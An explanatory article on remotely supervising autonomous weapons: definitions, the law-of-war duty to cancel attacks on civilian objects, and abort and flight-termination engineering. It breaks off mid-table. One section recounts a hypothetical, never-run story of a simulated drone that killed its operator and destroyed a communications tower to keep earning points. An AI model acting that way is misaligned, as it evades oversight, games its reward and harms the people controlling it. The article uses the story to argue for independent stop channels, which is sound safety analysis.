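# Remote supervision of autonomous weapons and the ability to call off attacks on non-military objects

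## What are remote overwatch and an abort capability?

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once a person has activated it. Remote overwatch is the supervision of such a weapon from a distance by someone who can see what it is doing and intervene. An abort is a command that stops one attack in progress. If the weapon selects a farmhouse or a school bus, a person with a live view and a working abort control might prevent the strike.

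States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a United Nations treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. They have not yet agreed on binding rules. In November 2026, the treaty's review conference gave government experts two more years to develop an instrument and did not settle whether it would be legally binding, as A News reported in *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

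### A definition by function

Whether a weapon is autonomous depends on which functions it performs and has little to do with its technical sophistication. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that acts as guardian of the law of armed conflict, defines an autonomous weapon as one that itself performs the two "critical functions" of selecting a target and attacking it. The ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019) counts searching, detecting, identifying and tracking as part of selecting. A weapon with a crude sensor and a few fixed rules can meet this definition, even though a drone that flies itself across a country may not. The person who launches an autonomous weapon works from a general target profile, such as any object that emits a certain radar signal, and so does not know which object the weapon will strike, or exactly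 when and where.

The treaty's expert group adopted a similar description by consensus in September 2026. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) explains that it covers systems capable of identifying, selecting and engaging a target, resulting in loss of life, without intervention by a human operator. According to an automatic United Nations transcript of the session, the group's chair stated for the record that a system's capability determines whether it fits the description, whatever purpose its designers had in mind. On that reading, a weapon is still autonomous if someone is watching it or if its users aim it only at objects. An earlier draft, the *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2025), had a clause to the same effect about objects.

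Several related technologies leave the choice of target to a person. A remotely piloted drone may navigate and hold its course by itself, but an operator picks the target and fires. Decision-support software sorts through imagery and recommends targets, and an officer then decides. The ICRC's *Frequently asked questions* on military AI lists these systems separately from autonomous weapons. Last-mile autonomy is software that takes over the final approach to a target a human has already chosen. Ukraine has interceptor drones that work this way. Outlook India reports that the operator selects an incoming drone and gives the order to engage, and the interceptor then guides itself to the target.

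The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, distinguishes semi-autonomous from autonomous weapons by when the target is chosen. In its *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), a weapon is semi-autonomous if a human chooses the target and then activates the weapon, and autonomous if a human activates the weapon and the weapon then chooses the target.

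The test works less well for groups of targets. The CBU-105, an American air-dropped weapon, releases 40 small munitions over a set of armoured vehicles, and each munition picks its own vehicle. The US Department of Defense calls weapons of this type semi-autonomous because a person selected the group. The chair of the UN expert group similarly distinguished a particular formation that the attackers have identified from a class of objects within which the system chooses, and treated only weapons that choose within a class as clearly autonomous. A Russian strike of July 2026 on a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, which killed three civilians, shows how hard this distinction can be to apply. Operators directed the drone towards the station, and onboard software then appears to have singled out the propane tanks, according to a New York Times investigation summarised by Outlook India. The strike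 used last-mile autonomy if the station was the target, but if the target was the tanks, the software chose them. The evidence comes from Ukrainian officers and specialists, some of whom examined the wreckage, and Russia has not publicly confirmed it.

### In, on and out of the loop

Engineers describe an autonomous machine as a loop in which sensors take in the surroundings, software processes the data, and the machine acts. A human is in the loop if the weapon attacks only with that person's approval, and on the loop if it attacks unless that person stops it. If no one is in a position to step in, the human is out of the loop. Outlook India points out that these are working terms, not agreed legal classes. If the operator is distracted, asleep or cut off from the weapon, an attack that needs approval doesn't happen, but one that the operator would have to stop goes ahead.

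Noel Sharkey, who chairs the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics and other experts, divides the ground more finely. Sharkey, in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, adapts a scale from research on how people supervise machinery. In the slightly modified version that Amoroso and Tamburrini give in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, the levels are roughly these:

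1. A person selects the target and initiates the attack.
2. Software suggests several targets and a person chooses among them.
3. Software selects the target and a person must approve it before the attack.
4. Software selects the target and attacks, under the supervision of a person who can override its choice and abort the attack.
5. Software selects targets and attacks on the basis of goals that people set beforehand, with no further human involvement.

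Levels 1 to 3 keep the human in the loop, and level 5 takes the human out of it. Remote overwatch is level 4, exercised from a distance. Sharkey himself considers level 4 unacceptable because the short veto period leaves the human no time for doubt. Amoroso and Tamburrini would make levels 1 and 2 the rule and allow level 4 as an exception, for weapons that defend sites or vehicles with people in them.

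The level of human control depends more on how a weapon is used than on its hardware. CNAS notes that the American air-defence systems Patriot and Aegis have an automatic mode for large raids and can revert quickly to human control, so one launcher may change levels within an afternoon. The level can also differ between functions of a single weapon. Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, separate trigger, targeting, navigation and mobility, and give the example of a Samsung sentry gun that finds targets through motion detectors but does not fire by itself. For overwatch, the functions that matter are targeting and trigger. A supervisor who can correct only the flight path does not have level 4 control in Sharkey's sense, unless the correction comes in time to make the weapon miss.

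The ICRC says a person on the loop needs continuous awareness of the situation, enough time to intervene, and a mechanism for intervening. For someone standing next to the weapon, the mechanism can be a physical switch. A remote supervisor depends on a permanent communication link, which has to carry information about the situation to the supervisor and commands back to the weapon.

### What "switching off" can mean

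The phrase covers several different acts, and a weapon that permits one of them may not permit the rest.

| Act | What the supervisor does | What is left afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Veto | Rejects a target before the attack on it begins | A weapon that goes on searching |
| Abort | Stops one attack in progress | A weapon that may attack again |
| Divert | Sends the weapon to another point, such as open ground | A live warhead in a less harmful place |
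| Recall | Orders the weapon back to a base or holding area | A weapon for later use |
| Disarm | Makes the warhead safe | A heavy object that still comes down |
| Destroy in flight | Blows the weapon up before it arrives | Debris over whatever lies below |
| Deactivate | Ends the ability of one weapon, or a whole group, to attack | No attack, on lawful targets either |

The right-hand column matters because stopping a machine is not always harmless. The ICRC remarks of civilian autopilots that an aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, and interrupting an autonomous system immediately can be more dangerous than waiting. The same is true of a munition in its final dive. An abort command rules out one outcome, so designers must decide in advance whether the weapon will then climb away, hit an empty field, or fall with its warhead safe. A gun is simpler to stop, since the operator only has to cease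 fire, but nobody can call back the rounds already in the air.

The acts also differ in their consequences for the side that uses them. A veto gives up one target, while deactivating a whole group during a rocket attack on the base it defends may lead to deaths there. A supervisor who can only shut down the whole group may well hesitate to intervene over a doubtful target when one with a veto button would not. The ICRC notes that a human can intervene in a low-level loop that governs a specific function or a higher one that governs the system's general goals, with different results. A single abort acts on the low-level loop, and a recall, which ends the mission, acts on the higher one.

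### What the supervisor has to recognise

A military objective is an object that contributes effectively to military action and whose destruction offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Every other object is a civilian, or non-military, object.

A tank in military service is a military objective by its nature, wherever it is. A school is a civilian object, but it can become a military objective if troops use it as a barracks or firing position. It becomes civilian again when they leave and the army has no further plans to use it. The law has no intermediate category for a bridge that both troops and civilians use. If an army moves supplies across the bridge and destroying it now would bring a definite military advantage, it is a military objective even while a bus is crossing. The expected harm to the bus's civilian passengers can still make the attack unlawful.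 Whether someone watching the bridge has good reason to abort an attack may therefore change within minutes.

Lawyers sort these cases by whether an object is military by nature or only by its use, purpose or location. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and returns to purely civilian use before the strike. The risk of such a change is much lower for missiles, tanks, military radars and warships, so the ICRC wants states to limit autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature. Earlier drafts of the expert group's text included this limit, but the summer 2026 draft did not.

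A supervisor may have to correct two kinds of error. One is misidentification, where the object was never military, as when the software matches a tractor to the profile of an armoured vehicle. The other is a change after launch, where the identification was right but the soldiers have since got off the bus, or a family has walked up to the tank. Attackers have a legal duty to cancel in either case if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective, but the supervisor needs different information for each. The supervisor needs a better look at the object than the software had, or more knowledge of what farm machinery looks like, to catch a misidentification. Catching a change depends on having followed events around the target, and a single sharp image may be useless. The weapon's own sensors are unlikely to detect such a change, since a bus has the same shape and much the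 same heat signature whoever is on board.

Human supervisors are fallible too. CNAS cites an analysis of operations in Afghanistan in which misidentified targets accounted for about half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused, and human operators made most of those mistakes. CNAS therefore expects better recognition software to help, at least in domains such as air defence. The finding is equally a reason to ask how much better a supervisor with a distant and partial view will do than the machine.

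### Ships and bases, and a drone over a town

Armed forces have used human-supervised autonomous weapons since the 1980s, mostly to shoot down incoming projectiles. The classic example is the American Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that protects ships at close range. Amoroso and Tamburrini group it with Israel's Iron Dome, which intercepts rockets, and MANTIS, a German system for protecting bases. When the radar detects a projectile, the system tracks it and, in automatic mode, fires without waiting for an order. The ICRC found that people monitor almost all such defences in real time and can divert or deactivate them; in many cases they can also verify a target before the attack. The ICRC cites a count published in 2017 by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, which found 154 weapon systems with some autonomy in targeting, 49 of which met the ICRC's definition of an autonomous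 weapon.

Supervision is comparatively manageable at such a site, mostly because of what the weapon targets and how it is used rather than the quality of the switch. The targets are mostly military by nature. An incoming mortar shell, for example, is not a civilian object and will not become one before it is intercepted. The surrounding area, open sea or the perimeter of a base, has few civilians. The weapon usually stays in one place, so its crew can learn what normally passes by, and they switch on the automatic mode only for limited periods. They often sit close enough to use physical controls. But they have little time to intervene, so supervision can fail even under these conditions. Air-defence systems have shot down friendly aircraft before an operator could deactivate them.

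A supervisor loses most of these advantages when a drone searches a town for vehicles. The drone moves, so the supervisor is always looking at a new scene. Most of what it passes over is civilian, and much of the rest is military only because of its use or location. This makes it more likely that an object will be misidentified or that its status will change after launch. Supervisory control, as the ICRC describes it, requires the user to predict how the system will behave. To do that, the user must also predict its environment, and hardly anyone can do so for a street in wartime. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) finds that armed forces still generally use autonomous weapons where civilians are absent, but warns that the constraints on place and target are loosening.

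The United States ran into this problem with LOCAAS, a weapon it developed after the 1991 Gulf War to hunt for hidden missile launchers. LOCAAS could fly 70 miles and then search 62 square miles, enough to cover a fair-sized city, for anything that matched its library of approved targets. According to CNAS, the tests succeeded, but the Department of Defense never fielded the weapon because its leaders thought the risk of unintended attacks was too high, especially as the search grew wider or longer. A data link to a human could have solved that problem, but it would also have raised the price and given the enemy something new to attack.

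## What does the law of war require when a target proves not to be military?

The main rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions and applies chiefly to wars between states. Its text, in the ICRC's *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949*, requires attackers to stop an attack once they learn that the target is not military. The treaty does not mention autonomous weapons, and lawyers disagree about whether this duty also obliges attackers to use weapons they can stop.

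### Distinction and precautions

Under the principle of distinction in Article 48, the parties to a conflict must at all times distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and may direct their operations only against military objectives. Article 52 applies this principle to objects and contains the definition of a military objective, including the condition that the military advantage must exist "in the circumstances ruling at the time". If there is doubt whether a house, a school or a place of worship is serving military action, Article 52 requires the attacker to presume that it is not.

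Article 57 turns the principle into steps. In all military operations, the parties must take constant care to spare civilians and civilian objects. For attacks it adds more specific duties:

- Those who plan or decide upon an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective.
- They must take all feasible precautions in choosing weapons and tactics, so as to avoid or at least minimise incidental harm to civilians.
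- They must not launch an attack if the civilian harm they expect would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. This is the rule of proportionality.
- An attack must stop if it becomes apparent that the target is not military, or that the harm would be excessive.
- Attackers must warn civilians in advance unless circumstances do not permit it.
- If several targets offer a similar advantage, attackers must choose the one that endangers civilians least.

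Quéguiner (2006), in *Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities*, points out that the duty of constant care covers "military operations", which include troop movements and manoeuvres before any fighting. The more specific duties cover only "attacks", meaning acts of violence against the adversary. A drone may search for hours before it strikes anything. Even if this search does not count as an attack, the drone's users owe constant care throughout the flight.

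### The duty to cancel, clause by clause

The duty to stop is in Article 57(2)(b), a single long sentence.

Under Article 57, "an attack shall be cancelled or suspended", but the wording doesn't specify who must act, whereas the preceding paragraph addresses "those who plan or decide upon an attack". Quéguiner, a legal adviser at the ICRC, concludes that the duty binds everyone involved, from the planners to the crew. Some states wanted a narrower rule. Switzerland entered a reservation limiting the duties in this part of Article 57 to commanders of a battalion or larger unit, but later withdrew it. The United Kingdom declared on ratifying the Protocol that the duty to cancel applies to those who have the authority and the practical possibility to do so. The British version would clearly cover a remote supervisor with a working abort control and standing orders to use it, but might not cover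 one who has to telephone a superior first.

Suspending an attack, unlike cancelling it, leaves the decision open while someone checks the target. In April 1999, NATO planners began to doubt whether a convoy that their aircraft had been attacking in Yugoslavia was military, since Yugoslav forces did not usually travel in such large columns. They suspended the operation for more than 20 minutes and sent in a slower, steadier aircraft to look. The convoy turned out to include civilian vehicles, and NATO cancelled the remaining attacks. Quéguiner approves of the pause but adds that the planners may still be liable, because they should have doubted the target before the first wave. Suspension is only possible if the weapon can wait somewhere while a person checks.

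The words *"if it becomes apparent"* make knowledge the test. Brazil proposed "if they perceive" instead at the conference that drafted the Protocol, and later recorded that it understood "apparent" to mean becoming aware or realising. So a supervisor who should have noticed the school bus but didn't has not broken this clause, although someone may have broken the duty to verify.

In the phrase "that the objective is not a military one or is subject to special protection", special protection covers, for example, medical units and cultural property. Suppose an aircrew has orders to destroy a command centre and sees a protective emblem on the building. On Quéguiner's account, which follows the Australian military manual, the crew must suspend the attack, report the emblem and ask for confirmation. If they receive no further evidence that the target is military, the attack stays suspended. The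 emblem is enough to require a pause even though the enemy may be misusing it.

The duty to cancel or suspend an attack also applies when the attack "may be expected to cause" excessive civilian harm. This part is harder for one operator to apply. If an army plans to destroy every bridge over a river to halt an advance, the military advantage comes from destroying them all, and a pilot who sees one bridge cannot measure it. Some commentators have argued that only those who give the orders can be responsible for weighing civilian harm against military advantage. Quéguiner disagrees, arguing that a tank driver who notices fleeing civilians sheltering under the target bridge must at least hold fire until they have left or a superior has confirmed the order in light of the new facts. A remote supervisor is in much the same position and may see the civilians without knowing the wider plan.

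### To whom must it become apparent when nobody is watching?

The law of war binds people, and a sensor reading that reaches no one makes nothing apparent to them. Read literally, the duty to cancel an attack therefore never arises for an unwatched weapon. An army could avoid the duty by choosing not to monitor its weapons, which the drafters can hardly have intended.

The other parts of Article 57 close most of this gap. Quéguiner notes that if time has passed between the decision to attack and the attack, the attacker must update the information and check that the target has not changed. The duty of constant care also continues. So if nobody was watching when a drone hit a bus, the legal question is whether the attacker took adequate precautions when it sent the drone out unwatched, rather than whether someone ignored what they knew.

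Once attackers know that the target is a school, they must stop the attack unless that is physically impossible, however valuable the mission is. The word "feasible" qualifies the duties to verify targets and to choose weapons carefully, but it does not appear in the clause on cancelling attacks.

In *Out of the Loop* (2013), Schmitt and Thurnher, who both taught law at the US Naval War College, adopt the usual definition of "feasible" as what is "practicable or practically possible", taking into account humanitarian and military considerations. Algeria's declaration on joining the Protocol (reproduced by WIPO, the UN agency for intellectual property) adds that the test depends on the information and means available at the time. For Schmitt and Thurnher, an attacker has to run extra risks only if a reasonable attacker in the same situation would, and the weapon's survival is one factor in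 deciding what is reasonable.

They still conclude that users of an autonomous weapon must make full use of its sensors, and may not send it out alone if outside help would measurably improve identification and is militarily feasible. For instance, users might first have to send a reconnaissance drone to narrow down where the enemy is, unless the risk to that drone is too high or other operations need it more. A live link to a human supervisor seems to count as outside help of this kind, at least where the supervisor would improve identification.

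### Which states the rules bind, and the rule at sea

*Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*, an online encyclopedia entry, lists 175 parties as of June 2025. The United States, Iran and Pakistan signed the Protocol but never ratified it, and Israel, India and Turkey did not sign. Customary law, which arises from the settled practice of states and binds them even without a treaty, covers most of the same rules. The ICRC considers the rules on the conduct of hostilities to be customary as well, in civil wars and in wars between states. Schmitt and Thurnher agree that Article 57 reflects custom. The US Air Force copied the clause on cancelling attacks into its own guidance in 1976, a year before states adopted the Protocol.

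The presumption that a house or school is civilian when its use is in doubt is less firmly established. The United States has criticised it, and it is unclear whether it is customary law. A state outside the treaty must still do what it can to find out whether a farmhouse is a military target, but it may deny that it is legally required to presume the farmhouse is civilian if doubt remains.

The Protocol's detailed provisions protect people and objects on land, including against attacks from ships and aircraft. For operations at sea or in the air, Article 57(4) requires only "all reasonable precautions". Naval lawyers therefore turn to the San Remo Manual, which is a restatement of the law by experts, not a treaty. Sparrow and Lucas (2016), in *When Robots Rule the Waves?*, quote its main precautions. Attackers must take all feasible measures to find out whether non-military objects are present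 in the area of attack, and all feasible precautions in their choice of methods and means to avoid or minimise collateral damage. The duty to stop also follows from the principle of distinction, which applies at sea as well, because a commander who continues an attack after learning that the target is a passenger ferry is deliberately attacking a civilian ship.

The manual also prohibits torpedoes that do not sink or otherwise become harmless at the end of their run. Treaty rules on some mines have a similar aim. The torpedo rule limits the danger after a miss, and a torpedo can comply with it even if nobody can recall it.

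### Does the law require a weapon that people can call off?

One view, which can be called the launch view, is that the law regulates the decision to launch and has never required a missile to be recallable. The argument runs as follows:

1. The law of targeting binds people, and with an autonomous weapon they make their decisions when they program and launch it.
2. A launch is lawful if the attackers have verified the target, chosen their weapon carefully and weighed the expected harm, using the information reasonably available to them.
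3. The duty to cancel applies only to a person who learns of the error and can still stop the attack.
4. Armies have long used weapons that nobody can stop after firing, and the Protocol does not prohibit them for that reason.
5. So a weapon without an abort capability is not unlawful on that account.

Schmitt and Thurnher come close to the first step in their discussion of proportionality. They write that, for the immediate future, humans will make the actual decision by launching the system into a particular environment, programming it beforehand or revising its criteria remotely, and that those humans remain fully responsible. The British declaration supports the third step. The examples of shells, unguided bombs and "fire and forget" missiles, which home in on a target after a pilot has chosen it, support the fourth.

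The opposing view, the control view, starts from the duty to cancel:

1. The duty exists because people make mistakes and circumstances change after the order.
2. A party may not put itself in a position where it cannot perform a duty.
3. A party that chooses a weapon nobody can stop does exactly this.
4. So it must either keep the ability to call the weapon off, or limit each attack in time and area so that people can decide again when circumstances change.

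Quéguiner strongly supports the first step. On this reading, the clause rests on the premise that the planners may have been wrong or that new information may arrive, so instructions issued in advance can never be final. But Quéguiner's examples are pilots and tank crews, who have the means to stop. Showing that an army must build those means into its weapons takes a further argument.

The second step has to supply that argument, and it is the weak point because no clause of the Protocol states the argument in general terms. The nearest is the duty to take precautions in choosing weapons, which extends only to what is feasible. The text better supports limiting each attack. Article 51 prohibits a bombardment that treats several clearly separate military objectives in a town as if they were one. A commander who sends a drone to look for vehicles all over a town and calls the whole search a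 single attack is doing something uncomfortably similar.

The two views are fairly close on the choice of weapons. Quéguiner thinks states have no duty to buy the most precise weapons on the market, but must use them when practically possible if they have them. Danielle Infeld, however, whom Quéguiner quotes, wrote in 1992 that no rule of war requires the most discriminating weapon. Other critics object that rich armies would have to meet a higher standard than poor ones. Quéguiner answers that "feasible" already ties the standard to what each party can do, and that the purpose of the law is to protect civilians, whoever is attacking them. Schmitt and Thurnher, who firmly oppose a ban on autonomous weapons, take a position similar to Quéguiner's. They hold that an army may use such a weapon only to achieve something that other readily available systems could not achieve with less collateral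 damage.

The same reasoning applies to an abort capability. An army has no general duty to acquire one. But if it has two equally effective weapons, and it can expect less civilian harm from the one that lets operators call off an attack, it should use that one. This requirement has a firm basis in Article 57. It is weaker than under the control view but stronger than the launch view's conclusion suggests.

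In April 1999, a NATO pilot had already launched a weapon at an enemy radar when he noticed a church nearby. He steered the weapon off the target, and it exploded in the woods. If he had dropped an unguided bomb, he could not have diverted it after release, and the duty to cancel the attack would not have protected the church.

### A shell and a drone

The launch view is easy to apply to a shell that takes 30 seconds to arrive. An observer has identified an enemy gun, the commander has weighed the risks, and little is likely to change before the shell lands. Civilians can still enter the area in that time. A bus travelling at 50 kilometres an hour covers more than 400 metres in 30 seconds, and in 1999 a passenger train ran onto the Grdelica bridge in Serbia after a NATO crew had launched a weapon at the bridge. But if the attackers had no reason to expect the bus, they have not broken the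 law.

On the control view, no party may choose a weapon that it cannot stop. That would make ordinary artillery unlawful, because a shell cannot be stopped once fired, and hardly anyone believes that artillery is unlawful. Defenders of the view can reasonably reply that a shell attack is already limited, since the crew has aimed at one place, the flight is short, and the commander can stop the next salvo. But in making this reply they give up the claim that every weapon needs an abort, and keep only the claim that people must be able to respond within a suitable time.

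A drone that searches for six hours is in the air 720 times as long as the shell. In that time, roads that were empty at dawn may fill with market traffic by noon, and soldiers may leave the school they were using. Here the control view seems right that somebody should be able to respond.

If the launch is the only decision, as the launch view holds, the attackers must be able to judge at that moment that the drone's targets will still be military in the sixth hour, anywhere in the search area. Schmitt and Thurnher themselves require operators to consider both the system's capabilities and the environment in which it will operate. An attacker might be able to make that judgment for tanks in an empty desert, but it is hard to see how one could make it for trucks in a town. The attacker would then have to shorten the search, shrink the area, restrict the targets or provide supervision. A supporter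 of the launch view can therefore deny that the law generally requires a means of aborting an attack and still find this flight unlawful without one.

Weapons such as the Tomahawk cruise missile, some versions of which may fly for about 100 minutes, fall between the two. Its operators' obligations when a target changes depend on whether the design allows them to divert the missile or abort the attack.

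Sparrow and Lucas argue that if an enemy warship surrenders after a submarine has launched a torpedo at it, the sinking is a tragedy but not a crime, whereas it is a war crime for a ship to fire on an enemy that has clearly surrendered. If an autonomous system is a weapon, like the torpedo, what matters is what the officer knew when deploying it. If it is more like the ship, it must be able to recognise that its target has surrendered. They add that even for a weapon, a delay of days rather than hours between deployment and attack might cast doubt on whether it is discriminating enough to be ethical. This suggests that six hours might be tolerable at sea but perhaps not in a town, which changes much faster than most stretches of ocean.

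### A weapon with no crew to lose

Risk to the attacker's own people is one of the main limits on what is feasible. A pilot who flies low to identify a convoy may be shot down, and the law can require a crew to accept only so much danger. Sparrow and Lucas, who work on military ethics, ask what happens to this limit when there is no crew.

They argue that the duty may become much more demanding if nobody on board can die, because the attackers can then reasonably send the machine closer and make it wait longer. An uncrewed submarine might have to launch sensor buoys, use active sonar or even surface to identify a ship, although each of these could reveal its position. It might also have to wait for a human supervisor to authorise the attack. On the strongest version of the argument, it would be unethical to operate such a vessel, and probably any other autonomous weapon, fully autonomously.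 Even if the software were as reliable as people at telling targets apart, they note, checking with a human might still be a reasonable further precaution.

Sparrow and Lucas then give two replies to their own argument. The first appeals to military necessity. A navy needs its vessels, crewed or not, so it would be unreasonable to call a precaution feasible if it would probably get the vessel destroyed in an engagement. The second is that lives may be at stake even when nobody is on board, because friendly forces relying on the machine may die if it is lost before it completes its mission. Sparrow and Lucas do not settle the matter and expect a difficult international debate about the right balance.

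The reply from military necessity has some legal support, because Schmitt and Thurnher also count the weapon's survival when they decide what is feasible. It is most convincing for a large, expensive submarine that has to stay hidden, and much less convincing for a loitering munition, an armed drone that waits over an area and destroys itself in striking a target. Its owner expects to lose it anyway, so the main drawback of a precaution is the risk of missing the target. The reply about friendly forces is strong when a weapon is defending a base against rockets. When a drone is hunting parked lorries far behind the front, it would be harder to show that waiting a minute for a supervisor's approval endangers anyone.

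## How does a remote abort work, and is there time for it?

Checking with a supervisor has little downside while a weapon is still searching, but once the weapon has begun its final approach, the whole exchange has to happen within seconds.

### From the camera to the turn

Suppose a loitering munition mistakes a tractor for an armoured vehicle and starts to dive. A remote supervisor can save the tractor only if all of the following happen in order:

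1. The weapon's camera films the scene, and the link carries the picture to the supervisor's screen.
2. The supervisor notices that the vehicle is a tractor.
3. The supervisor decides to abort, perhaps after asking a superior.
4. The command travels back to the weapon.
5. The weapon obeys.
6. It comes down somewhere harmless.

The supervisor always sees the weapon a little behind its true position because the video takes time to arrive. A picture relayed through a geostationary satellite, about 36,000 kilometres above the equator, takes roughly a quarter of a second to reach the ground, and compressing and unpacking the video adds more. If the weapon is travelling at 40 metres per second and the video is one second late, the weapon is 40 metres closer to the tractor than it appears on screen. The abort command then takes roughly another quarter of a second to go back through the satellite.

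People usually take longer to respond than signals take to travel, and organisations can take longer still. This happened in April 1999, when NATO attacked a convoy near Djakovica before suspending the operation. A committee later reviewed the campaign for the prosecutor of the ICTY, the United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. By its reconstruction, someone voiced doubt about the convoy at about 12:40, and the order to suspend came at about 13:00. One F-16 appears to have dropped three more bombs between 12:35 and 12:45. The pilots could have stopped as soon as they were ordered to, but the order came about 20 minutes after the doubt was raised.

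### What the command acts on

Designers can connect the abort command to different parts of the weapon, and their choice determines how late the command can arrive and still help.

- Guidance: the weapon receives a new aim point or an instruction to climb away, and it needs time and room to turn.
- Fuze: the command prevents the warhead from exploding. This can work until just before impact because the weapon doesn't have to go anywhere else, but it still hits. A 500-kilogram missile at 250 metres per second carries about 16 megajoules of energy, as much as nearly 4 kilograms of TNT.
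- Motor: cutting the thrust brings down a weapon that is still cruising some distance away. It makes little difference in a dive, when gravity and momentum do most of the work.
- Control surfaces: moving the fins or rudder to an extreme position makes the weapon tumble, so that it can no longer glide to the target.
- Destruct charge: a small explosive breaks up the weapon in the air.

It is probably sensible for a small drone to steer away if there is time and to disable its fuze if there isn't. A 10-kilogram drone at 40 metres per second has about as much kinetic energy as a small car at 14 kilometres per hour. The impact could kill someone, but it would do far less damage than a live warhead.

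### Why test ranges keep the stop command separate

If a missile veers off course during a test because its guidance computer has failed, a stop command sent through that computer might fail too. Test ranges therefore require a flight termination system, which has its own receiver and power supply and can end the flight even if the guidance computer is not working.

The Range Commanders Council's *Flight Termination Systems Commonality Standard* (2025), usually called RCC 319, contains the current American rules. It requires the termination system to keep working if any other system on the vehicle fails. The command goes straight from the receiver to the devices that arm the termination charge, without passing through the guidance computer. No single fault may disable the system, or set it off by accident in a way that puts people at unacceptable risk. Once termination starts, nobody can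 reverse it. The range's own safety staff control the consoles and make the decision, rather than the team that wants its missile to complete the test.

RCC 319 requires a predicted reliability of at least 0.999 at 95 per cent confidence, which means engineers must be 95 per cent confident that the system would work at least 999 times in 1,000. To show this by trials alone, they would need about 3,000 successes in a row, because a system with a reliability of exactly 0.999 would have just under a 5 per cent chance of passing 2,995 trials without a failure. No range could afford that many trials. The Range Commanders Council instead treats the requirement as met if the builder follows the design rules, tests the components thoroughly and checks the whole system before flight, so the figure is an engineering prediction rather than a record of past performance.

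Much of the reliability comes from duplication. If two receivers each work 97 per cent of the time and fail independently, at least one works 99.91 per cent of the time. The gain disappears if a single broken cable can disable both, so RCC 319 calls for separate cables and connectors and, where possible, for mounting the duplicates far apart. The US Code of Federal Regulations (2011) set the same 0.999 reliability figure for rocket launches, and SSC's *Esrange FTS Range Approval Process* applies RCC 319, with minor changes, at a launch site in northern Sweden.

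The rules for uncrewed aircraft come closest to the case of an autonomous weapon. An autonomously piloted vehicle must have a radio link reserved for termination. For a remotely piloted vehicle with an autopilot, the ordinary control link may serve as the backup, but it must not be able to override the independent termination system. An army could build a combat drone the same way, with one link for flying it and another for stopping it.

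Range safety officers, however, have an easier task than someone supervising a weapon in a war. They compare the missile's track with a line on a map, and they don't have to tell a school bus from a troop carrier. They have also cleared people from the area where the debris will fall. RCC 319 also covers autonomous termination units, which end a flight without a command from the ground. Such a unit could stop a weapon that strayed outside its search area, but it would not detect a school bus within that area. Weapons in combat normally fly without range termination systems, which take up weight and space and which an enemy could trigger.

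### The drone that turned on its operator

In May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then in charge of AI testing for the US Air Force, told a conference in London about a simulated drone whose software had learned to destroy air-defence missile sites and earned points for each one. A human operator sometimes refused it permission to attack. In Hamilton's story, the drone killed the operator because these refusals kept it from earning points. After its trainers penalised it for killing the operator, it destroyed the communications tower that carried the operator's orders.

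Hamilton later said that he had misspoken and that this was a thought experiment the Air Force had never run, so the story is not evidence of how any real drone behaves. In *US Air Force military simulation of AI operated drone*, a statement for the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, Conboy accepted the Air Force's word that there had been no AI simulation but still cited the story as a reason for a treaty.

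The design flaw in the story still matters. The stop order has to pass through the same software that loses points by obeying it. With a separate safety channel, the order would reach the fuze or the destruct charge directly, regardless of how the software scored it. Killing the operator or destroying the tower would still cut off the channel, so the drone would also need a rule for losing the signal. RCC 319 has one for test flights, which requires an autonomously piloted vehicle that loses its termination link to end up in a condition that keeps it inside the evacuated area. With a rule like this, the software would gain nothing by attacking the tower.

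Even if the abort command has a separate channel, the supervisor still sees the target through the drone's own camera and relies on the drone's software to transmit and label the picture. If the software labels a tractor "armoured vehicle", the supervisor may not press the stop button, however reliable it is.

### Which weapons can people stop after launch?

Some loitering munitions have a wave-off function. The American Switchblade, which a soldier can launch from a tube, sends back video from its nose, and the operator can break off the attack during the final approach and try again. The weapon is small and fairly slow, and the operator watching the video can stop it without relaying the decision through anyone else.

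The Block IV Tomahawk cruise missile has a two-way satellite link that lets controllers send it to a different target or make it circle. This is useful if troops leave the target building an hour after launch and someone reports it, but much less useful if a mistake becomes visible only in the last few seconds, since the missile flies at roughly the speed of an airliner.

*Taming Killer Robots* (Cook, 2019) describes a weapon with no remote abort function. The Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition that hunts radars, can search for up to two and a half hours without an operator controlling it. Crews also have nothing to do after launching a "fire-and-forget" missile, but a person has already picked its target and the flight is usually short. The Harpy flies for longer, and nobody has chosen its individual target. If anything makes this tolerable, it is that air-defence radars are military by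 nature.

Robert Work, the former US deputy secretary of defense who wrote the CNAS paper, opposes any general rule that people must be able to deactivate a weapon at every stage. His example is the CBU-105. Its 40 munitions strike within seconds of release, so supervising them would take 40 operators, each watching one munition and ready to stop it. Work warns that such a rule might push commanders towards unguided bombs, which could kill more civilians.

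The objection is convincing for the last few seconds of a CBU-105 attack. It is weaker earlier, because one person could cancel the release of all 40 munitions, and it is very weak against a rule for weapons that search for hours. Work himself suggests that, where feasible and valuable, designers include points at which a controller reviews the situation and decides whether the weapon should continue. The last such point has to come before the attack becomes too fast for anyone to follow.

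### The time condition

The abort window is the time between the moment an error can be seen and the last moment at which a command can still prevent the harm. An abort can succeed only if this window is longer than all the delays put together. For a weapon flying straight at its target, the condition is:

distance at which the error is visible > speed × total delay + distance needed to turn away

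The following cases do not describe particular weapons. Suppose the picture takes 1 second to arrive, the supervisor needs 4 seconds to notice the error and 4 more to decide, and the command takes 1 second to reach the weapon and take effect. The total delay is 10 seconds.

| | Drone | Missile |
|---|---|---|
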